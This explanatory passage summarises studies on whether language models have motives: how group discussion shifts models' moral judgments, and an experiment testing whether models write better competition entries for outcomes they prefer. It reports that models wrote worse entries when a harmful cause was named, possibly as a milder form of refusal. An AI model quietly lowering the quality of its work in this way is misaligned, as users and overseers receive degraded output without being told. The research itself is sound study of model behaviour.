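Matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model has people's motives. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then after discussion in groups of two or three. After discussion, the models became more willing to approve of harming one person to save several, as people do. The researchers then used a questionnaire that separates three influences on such judgments: concern for consequences, respect for moral norms, and a preference for doing nothing. In an earlier study, people's judgments shifted because discussion made them more sensitive to consequences. The models' judgments seemed to shift because discussion either weakened their respect for norms or made them more impartial. The final judgments alone would not have revealed this apparent difference.

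Zhou and Ackerman looked for motives by testing whether models would work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly. They asked each model to write a competition entry, which could be an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models then judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

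| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large average effect is very unlikely. Mentioning a harmful cause did make the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a milder form of refusal.

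The result has other possible explanations. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, or they may write at about the same level unless someone asks for more, as many salaried employees do. A ranking could also affect what a model recommends without affecting how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about where to donate reflected their preferences, but those preferences had mixed effects or none on how well the models performed tasks. The ranking matters to a person who asks a chatbot which charity to support, even if the chatbot would make no effort of its own to bring the outcome about.
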